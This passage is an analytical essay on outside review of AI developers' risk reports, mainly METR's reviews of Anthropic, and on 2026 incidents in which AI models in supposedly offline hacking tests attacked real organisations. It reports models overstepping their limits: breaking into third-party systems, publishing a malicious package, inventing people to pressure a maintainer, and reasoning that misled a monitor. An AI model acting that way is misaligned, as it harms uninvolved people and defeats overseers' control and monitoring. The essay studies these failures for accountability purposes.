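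Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions it planned to make. METR found them relatively small. The redacted material covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that this material was either commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and judged the redactions justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic's word alone that a paragraph without a mark is complete.

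Only one group of redactions affected METR's assessment. They covered estimates of how much "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 compared with earlier models, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. (Effective compute is the computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms.) Anthropic relied on this material to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise it, and the public report now mentions that METR received it. METR thought it was right to withhold the figures. But METR's agreement that the conclusion also applies to Opus 4.1 depends on them, so the public has to trust METR on that point.

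METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it used for GPT-5. A summary of OpenAI's answers for GPT-5 was published, but METR could publish only the questions it asked Anthropic. METR asked for more detail on some points, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of a model. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the work behind it. A reviewer can hardly test the answer to that last question and has to assume that the company is replying in good faith.

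METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without spelling them out in its reasoning, in which case Anthropic's tests might not reveal them. METR thought this unlikely, but the possibility slightly lowered its confidence. It also had smaller objections. Anthropic had cited the model's weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, but METR thought this was barely evidence. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by feigning weakness, since people give weak models fewer opportunities, but METR replied that such a model might prefer to wait.

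An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. The exchange improved the report, but readers can't see many of the faults that METR first found.

### Why METR published some reviews twice

METR (2026) next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, using a copy that included five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR reviewed the February 11 version and then the March 3 revision, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them. The March revision was not yet public, so METR promised a further review if the published text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a developer could publish a different text from the one the reviewer had approved.

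Having two versions mattered more for the February 2026 risk report, because METR thought the section on automated research did not support its conclusion. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. The argument drew on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", which a reader with only the summary would have been unlikely to notice.

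METR raised another objection that became important later in the year. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but METR argued that AI could greatly speed up research before then, which might also be dangerous.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had become available since the model's release: METR's own tests, and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would wrongly assume that Anthropic's report had given enough evidence for its conclusion.

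The original review covers the report as METR received it, and the updated one covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends that people read the original. Publishing only the update would have let readers judge Anthropic's reasoning from a text that METR had helped to correct, much as happened with the 2025 pilot.

Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions this time, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that outsiders could not see, including internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much a report leaves out, because a company that summarises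 a survey in a sentence and never includes the data has no data to redact.

### The August 2026 report on misalignment

METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues published one on misalignment, the subject of the longest argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from narrower faults. The misalignment section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is not an outside check.

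Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because they worked from the internal report alone. They could test whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether it had described that evidence accurately. If Anthropic had overstated how well its monitoring works, for example, they could have caught this only if the text contradicted itself or something they already knew. Anthropic's factual statements therefore remained attested claims, even after outsiders had read the private report.

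Anthropic had the power to veto the review and redacted nothing from it. But the risk report has a private version and a redacted public one, so someone who checks the reviewers' comments against the public version may not be reading the same passages the reviewers read.

### Had AI doubled the speed of research?

METR's other review concerned a claim that readers could more easily mistake for a settled fact. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That speed is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities. The LessWrong forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".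 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A small difference in acceleration can therefore determine whether the company is expected to have these measures in place.

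METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It had read the private version of the risk report and had extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

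METR based this judgement on both the private report and the other data, so the judgement does not show that Anthropic gave different answers in private and in public. Anthropic may have used the same cautious wording in both versions while its internal data pointed to something faster.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different quantities. In a separate assessment published the same day, METR's headline estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's August statement instead compared its speed with what it would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then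 be multiplying Anthropic's speed by 2/1.2, or about 1.67, which is less than a doubling.

However, the policy refers to progress before AI assistance. Anthropic's researchers were probably already getting some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so the true starting pace may have been lower than the one METR used, which would make the multiple higher. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. "Plausible" is about as strong a word as this evidence supports. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

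The different dates and definitions don't fully excuse the August report, because METR's criticism was about acceleration already under way when Anthropic wrote it.

### The assessment that Anthropic redacted

METR's staff worked on the separate assessment from August 12 to October 29. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the assessment covers only Anthropic and is unrelated to METR's inquiry into that year's hacking incidents.

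METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, headcounts, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed in advance, but excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

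The main published evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic combines its models' scores into an index adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

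This is a rare chance to measure what private data add to a public estimate. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, and 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. But the private scores help to rule out another explanation. Mowshowitz points out that, with only the released models, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models' scores don't fit that explanation. The trend is METR's finding, but the scores behind it are attested, because Anthropic supplied them.

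METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The most dramatic figure it received came from informal Slack polls, in which employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. In its review of the February report, METR had also discounted a staff survey that pointed the other way.

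METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, given diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on growing compute. Most of those who worked on the project changed their minds, though some disagreement remained. This is a point in the estimate's favour, since the reviewers were not looking to confirm what they already believed. However, much of what persuaded them is missing from the public version.

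METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic left the main conclusions intact but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's contract let it disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In the public version, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. The table below shows which parts of the answers to four questions remained after the redactions. It draws on METR's statements and on accounts by 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz and KSL.

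| Question | Published | Redacted or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving? | The estimate of about twice the earlier rate, with the benchmark trend | More detailed estimates |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | The estimate of about 80%, with results from interviews and polls | Most of the reasoning behind the estimate |
| Will anything slow progress in the next 12 months? | METR saw no significant bottleneck but is not confident | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
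| What data did METR see? | A summarised list | The detailed description |

The redactions affect the third question most. Anyone can examine the published benchmark trend, but it covers the past year, and the danger depends on whether the acceleration continues. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A reader without that information is unlikely to form a reliable view and can only adopt METR's.

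METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, given the importance of the questions. That candour makes its reassurances about redactions, such as those in its Frontier Risk Report, easier to believe.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR's own account is less definite. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR also warned that it might have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify and because Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. But further automation might be speeding up progress more than METR had allowed for. With most of the evidence redacted,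 readers can't tell which of these errors is more likely.

### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said METR had been completely free to form them. He also conceded the main complaint, writing "We redacted a lot" and acknowledging that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

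McCandlish said Anthropic redacted the details of what was driving the acceleration because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

The roadmap argument is serious. If a research method has doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it could well lead competitors to copy it, and a safety organisation should not want that. But the argument is more convincing for descriptions of methods than for estimates of their effect, because competitors would learn much more from an explanation of how Anthropic achieved the acceleration than from a more precise measure of it. Rivals can still learn from a number which line of research is working.

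Both reasons also apply only to publication, so they don't explain why only METR should see the full report. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to read it, and endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic's information. Legislators could leak it, but that risk is much smaller than the risk of putting a roadmap online.

It is unclear whether disclosure served Anthropic's commercial interests. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what KSL said could be the largest such offering ever. Investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress but be less pleased to learn that Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, so the economists' rule that a seller hides bad news is little help here. Anthropic did let METR publish its least comfortable conclusion, that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold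 by July.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its standing against its Responsible Scaling Policy and its new security measures. Readers could then compare the company's account with METR's, but the analysis would not supply the missing evidence unless Anthropic disclosed more of it.

### One reviewer and one company

METR judged the difference between the private and public evidence to be minor in 2025, but in November 2026 the evidence left out of the public version included most of what had persuaded the reviewer. These reviews don't show how often either happens, because Anthropic cooperated with every one and a company with more to hide might never invite a reviewer. Some companies publish no risk report, so they have no public version to compare.

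The amount of redaction is also a poor basis for comparing companies, because it depends on what the reviewer asked for and what the company agreed to share. In 2025 METR asked mainly about Anthropic's argument and the evidence for it. In 2026 it asked for figures on training compute, algorithms and unreleased models, and most of the best evidence it received was too sensitive to publish. A company that refused those requests would have had far less to redact, and its public report might have looked more complete.

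The reviews also provide little evidence of how reliable METR itself is. For the public, its statements that the 2025 redactions were justified and that the evidence removed in 2026 supported its conclusions are attested claims. Anthropic could have them checked without publishing anything more by giving the same private material to a second evaluator that had not seen METR's conclusions. If that evaluator also estimated that work had accelerated by a factor of about two and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, readers would no longer depend on METR's judgement alone.

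## The 2026 incidents in which test systems were wrongly believed to be offline

A second evaluator can correct the first only if it hasn't made the same mistake. Irregular supplies Anthropic with environments for hacking tests, and both companies assumed that Anthropic's models could not reach the internet from them. They were wrong, and in at least seven test runs in 2026 a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The transcripts recorded what had happened, but nobody at either company noticed until July.

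### How the incidents came to light

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine on a network and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Each prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which Anthropic had assumed but not tested. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Anthropic attributed the open connection to both a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither knew about. A misconfiguration is unintended, but a misunderstanding could mean that Irregular had left the connection open on purpose and thought Anthropic knew. Neither Anthropic's first account nor Irregular's later one makes clear which it was, or which company should have checked.

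Anthropic has disclosed four incidents:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, tried eight times to quit the task, and then broke into a third party's machine, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and in four runs extracted credentials and reached a database of customer or business records.
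- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on July 21 prompted Anthropic to begin looking for such cases on July 23. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had identified three of the incidents, the earliest from April. On July 27 it told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its account on July 30.

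Anthropic's staff discovered the January incident in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside inquiry that had not yet begun. They found it in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic disclosed the incident on September 9, about eight months after the run, and said it had by then notified everyone affected.

Anthropic took only a week in July to find, investigate and publish three break-ins, which shows that the evidence was not especially hard to find once somebody looked. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, so anyone who read one of those transcripts to the end could have reported the problem. Reading one would have taken patience, because the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Someone could also have checked for an internet connection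 before the first run by trying to load a web page from a test machine.

Nobody flagged any of these incidents until July. The January run was already in Anthropic's records when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and when METR reviewed the sabotage report on that model in March. Neither organisation knew of the run, so neither could have concealed it, but the documents they published would have read the same if they had.

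### Anthropic's two searches

For its July review, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later blamed the missed transcripts on its reliance on an AI agent for the search, which it had chosen because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Another weakness was that Anthropic had to decide which tests might have had an internet connection, and the incidents had happened because it was wrong about which tests had one.

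The second search was about 3,400 times as large as the first. Anthropic gathered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, so that the search would depend much less on anyone's idea of which machines were online. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

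The second search caught all four incidents, which is encouraging, but four cases are a weak test. A method that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The wording of the result also does not rule out milder cases. The conclusion that no comparable incident remains is much better supported than it was in July, but it is still an attested claim about records that only Anthropic can search.

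### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents even more than its count of them.

| Subject | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Three incidents in six runs, the earliest in April | Four incidents in seven runs, the earliest in January |
| What the models believed | Claude took the real systems for part of the exercise | Claude's reasoning leaned towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it |
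| Kind of failure | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment | Two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness |
| The research model that stopped | A reason for "cautious optimism" | Possibly luck, since it went on attacking in most reruns |

The July explanation relied on the models' reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic had warned that its account might change and that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but it did not add a similar warning to its statements about what Claude believed. In September it acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose.

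Anthropic's main new evidence came from resampling, or rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after changing the information in front of it. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was not a simulation, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that the model had received during the attack, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This suggests that the model's pursuit of its task had distorted its judgement, because misleading results should have misled the fresh copies too.

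In July, Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as the only one of the three models that kept attacking after learning that it was probably dealing with a real system. In later tests, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now considers Mythos 5 the most worrying of the three. In July, Anthropic had also treated the research model's decision to stop as consistent with a trend towards better behaviour in newer models, but the reruns gave little support to that reading.

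Anthropic has studied the January incident in less depth. SC Media reports that when Anthropic staff asked the Opus 4.6 version about the machine it had attacked, it answered 79% of the time that the machine was a target built for the exercise and 21% of the time that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. These answers are the model's own account of its beliefs, and Anthropic had just warned against relying on such accounts alone.

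Anthropic stood by some of the July account. It still found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done, and it still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the machines had been offline. But it could not find a single root cause in the models' training, and it conceded that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment of this severity. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

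The new explanation also affects how far other evaluators can rely on a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the monitor accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 relied partly on a monitor that read reasoning. The Mythos 5 incident shows that such a monitor may be misled even without deliberate concealment, if the model's reasoning has led it to a convenient but false conclusion.

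Anthropic's first explanation was more comfortable for the company because it placed most of the fault in the test setup. Anthropic replaced that explanation within six weeks, based on its own evidence, and published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine. Waiting until September to publish everything would have been worse, since the affected organisations and other developers needed to know quickly. But Anthropic could have labelled its view of the models' beliefs as a partial finding in July without delaying publication.

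### What the other companies disclosed

Irregular works for several developers, so Anthropic's discovery was immediately relevant to Anthropic's competitors. On July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident. The cases became public over about two months.

| Organisation | When it gave a public account | What it described |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 and September 9 | Four incidents in seven runs |
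| OpenAI | August 4 | One real website, which a model entered in one of Irregular's tests |
| Meta | First week of August | One company, which a model breached in one of Irregular's tests |
| Irregular | Later in August | One test scenario in detail, with no total |
| Google | September | Three companies, which a Gemini model entered in a test by Irregular in May |

OpenAI (2026) explained that the fictional target's name matched a real domain, as in the Opus 4.7 case. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for it. OpenAI did not name the model, date the run or say how many runs were involved. It relied on Irregular for its statement that the incident affected nothing beyond the site's own data, and noted that Irregular's audit was still under way.

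Meta and Google both confirmed their cases through the press. Willison (2026), a blogger on software and AI, quotes Google's confirmation from a news report. Google's case became public about four months after the test and at least seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure.

Adding these accounts together doesn't give the total number of victims. Irregular says that models from different customers attacked the same real domain, so the website in OpenAI's account may well belong to the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, and the sum would then count one victim twice. Only Irregular was in a position to identify these overlaps. The sum could also be too low, because 15 systems ran the package that Mythos 5 published and Anthropic treats this as a single incident.

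### Irregular's account and its critics

In early August a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients had experienced the problem. Its spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and the company could not give further details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The spokesperson also said that there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant faults in the setup or undisclosed incidents.

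Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later that month. The company said its engineers had chosen a fictional company name and did not notice that it matched a real domain. It wrote of "a handful" of cases and said that incidents had occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it did not give the number of incidents or simulations. It argued that the public disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue and were therefore "not materially separate incidents".

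Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, and the distinction matters to anyone whose systems a model entered. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* also reports his view that Irregular contradicted itself by referring elsewhere to many different incidents at multiple organisations. That criticism is weaker, because Irregular may have been including cases outside its own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

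Woodward also noticed that Irregular offered three explanations for the matching name. It blamed human oversight, said the real domain was not widely known, and pointed out that new domains are constantly being created. Irregular proposed checking names again before every run, which would help if somebody had registered the domain after the test was designed, but much less if the domain already existed and a routine search had missed it. Irregular did not say which had happened.

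Other critics thought Irregular was excusing failures in its basic job. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said it should have solved its monitoring problems before selling tests. Woodward complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Only someone with Irregular's logs can check its rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000.

Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. This is a good reason to connect some tests on purpose, but it doesn't justify telling a model that it is offline when it isn't. Irregular also says that it made internet access available unintentionally.

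Its explanation for the late discovery is stronger. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and the attacks on real systems usually came late in a run, after hundreds of turns. A monitor that looks for hacking would flag nearly everything the model does in a hacking test. A useful monitor has to distinguish an attack on a permitted machine from the same attack on somebody else's. But a simpler monitor could have watched for any traffic leaving the test network, since none was supposed to leave.

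The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether it had notified the affected third parties. Irregular now states in its post that it ensured they were notified, so either the company added this later or The Record overlooked it.

Irregular's omission of a total is harder to explain. It wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its case until September. Irregular may not have known in August about the Gemini incidents, or may not have considered Google a relevant customer. It may also have known and kept quiet for Google's sake, since a total higher than the sum of the public cases would have revealed that another customer was involved. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct. Such silence, like METR's about its own access, is harmless when it protects only a developer's release plans, but in this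 case it would have kept the public from learning of real break-ins.

Irregular's account also conflicts with Anthropic's. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic had described a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gave few details of how it had fixed the problems. A customer who wanted to know whether its own tests were affected would have had to ask Irregular and rely on its answer.

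### The UK AI Security Institute's report on its own tests

In the same summer, UK AISI reported a failure in tests that it had designed and run itself. It had deliberately connected the test machines to the internet so that the models could download tools. It had assumed, without testing, that a model would not use the connection against real people.

On July 28, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Within about an hour, it had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published about a week later, gives the figures that Irregular's account lacked. UK AISI had tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.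 In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

UK AISI also described its own mistakes. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It detected the activity through general security monitoring because it had not built real-time monitoring for the tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope.

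In an independent account of part of the same incident, OpenAI described both of Sol's actions and reported that the prompt had named the permitted networks and listed several systems as out of bounds. UK AISI had said that it gave the models no specific instruction about how they could use the internet. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only UK AISI's summary might have thought the models had less guidance than they did.

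UK AISI acknowledged that its report was incomplete. It could not yet say how far the models had understood that their actions were real, and it was still searching its past tests for similar behaviour. On October 23, UK AISI and Anthropic published further analysis. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that UK AISI found Mythos 5 continued the attack even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. UK AISI's conclusions, like Anthropic's, became less favourable to the model after a closer look.

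Openness was easier for UK AISI than for Irregular in some respects. UK AISI has no paying customers, and because one set of tests involved both Anthropic and OpenAI, it did not have to coordinate several separate disclosures. But it depends on both companies for early access to their models, and it still named the models involved in the tests.

### Causes and frequencies

The disclosures are case reports, detailed accounts of a few events that someone noticed. A good case report can show that something is possible and trace the steps that led to it. These incidents show that a model in a test will not necessarily leave outsiders alone just because its prompt describes a simulation.

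A case report can also identify a necessary condition. No model could have attacked a real company from a machine that was truly offline, so the open connection was one cause of Anthropic's incidents. But it was not enough on its own to produce an attack, since by Irregular's account the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. In UK AISI's tests, every model had internet access, but 112 of the 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action.

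Comparing the cases suggests that models may also search more widely when the permitted route is blocked. Opus 4.6 had disabled its target, Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its own, the research model could not reach its target, and some of UK AISI's models had the faulty prompt. But the accounts don't include the number of models that met a blocked route and gave up, and UK AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the model had everything it needed. The pattern is a good reason to test this explanation with an experiment.

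Resampling is a kind of experiment because it changes one thing and holds the rest of the transcript fixed. In the October analysis that Kumari describes, Anthropic replayed the UK AISI incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The situation alone can't explain such a large difference, so something about Mythos 5 also mattered. But the 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point. The other models started from a position Mythos 5 had created, which they might never have reached by themselves.

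None of this gives a reliable estimate of how often such incidents happen. Three rates can be calculated from the disclosures:

| Source of the figures | Rate | What is divided by what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | About 1 in 23,500 | Six runs with a break-in, out of 141,006 searched |
| Irregular | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Incidents out of "advanced simulations", with neither number published |
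| UK AISI | About 1 in 12 | Ten runs with unsanctioned actions, out of 122 |

UK AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the tests were because the groups counted different things. UK AISI included failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained access. Anthropic also divided by every run it searched, whether or not the machine was online. Estimating how often a model attacks a real system when it can reach one requires the number of runs with a working connection, which neither Anthropic's July account nor Irregular's provides.

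UK AISI's figures come closest, because all of its runs were online. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) contained unsanctioned actions. However, the runs were not independent, so one bad run may have made others more likely. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and Sol's first unsanctioned action relied on a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. The five remaining models took no such action in 44 runs, which by the earlier 3/n rule is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

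The conditions were also unusual, because the models had instructions to hack and the evaluators had turned off safeguards that customers' versions normally include. Anthropic found that one of its released safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A bank that wants to use a model for customer service therefore can't apply any of the three rates to its own system, but it can ask whether anyone has tested how the model behaves when a task becomes impossible.

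Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incidents to get more controlled figures. In one of them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. These figures are still hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was a simulation.

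Outsiders know only about the incidents that somebody looked for. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and a developer or evaluator that has reported no incident may not have searched its transcripts.

### METR's inquiry into the Anthropic incidents

Anthropic's explanation of the causes still rests on its own analysis of its models. In July it was discussing an outside review with METR, and by September 9 the two had signed an agreement for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The investigation was to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it, compared with six days for the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic said that METR would have wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees could share confidential information with METR.

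According to The Decoder, METR had already said that such an inquiry should ask what "motives" lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how they arose from its training and the conditions of its use. It preferred independent researchers to do this work, or at least to review it in depth. METR could add most by looking for a root cause in training, since Anthropic's own search for one had been inconclusive. It could also check whether the second search was as thorough as Anthropic says, and determine whether the open connection was a misunderstanding or a slip.

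METR appears to have published no findings by late November. Its list of updates had no report on the incidents on November 23, and neither did its list of risk assessments and model evaluations on November 20. These lists are imperfect evidence, because both also omitted METR's published investigation of the Hugging Face attack. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended around November 4, but the two parties may have extended them. The delay is therefore no reason to suspect that the inquiry has failed or that Anthropic has blocked a report.

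Neither the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues nor METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic was part of this inquiry. UK AISI said in August that it also intended METR to review its own incident, and that the two were still working out the scope. METR's November lists included no report on that incident either.

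## What the law requires to be reported to regulators and deployers

The companies involved in the 2026 incidents largely chose when to tell the public. The European Union and three American states now have laws that set reporting deadlines, some as short as 24 hours. These laws place almost all the duties on developers. They don't oblige an outside organisation that tests a model to report its findings to a regulator, and they entitle deployers to much less information than regulators.

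| Law | Who must report | What about outside evaluations | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models | Results, the evaluators' access, and any available reports | The EU's AI Office | At release, or up to 15 business days later. Serious incidents: 2 to 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers (for incidents, smaller ones too) | A summary of the evaluators' role | The public. Incidents: the state's Office of Emergency Services | At release. Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
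| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | A summary of how far evaluators were involved | The public. Incidents: an office in the Department of Financial Services | At release. Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in danger |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from January 2027 | As in California | The extent of their involvement, and from 2028 an annual audit | The public. Incidents and audits: the emergency management agency and attorney general | At release. Incidents: as in New York. Audits: 30 days |

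The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no legal duty to these.

### The European Union

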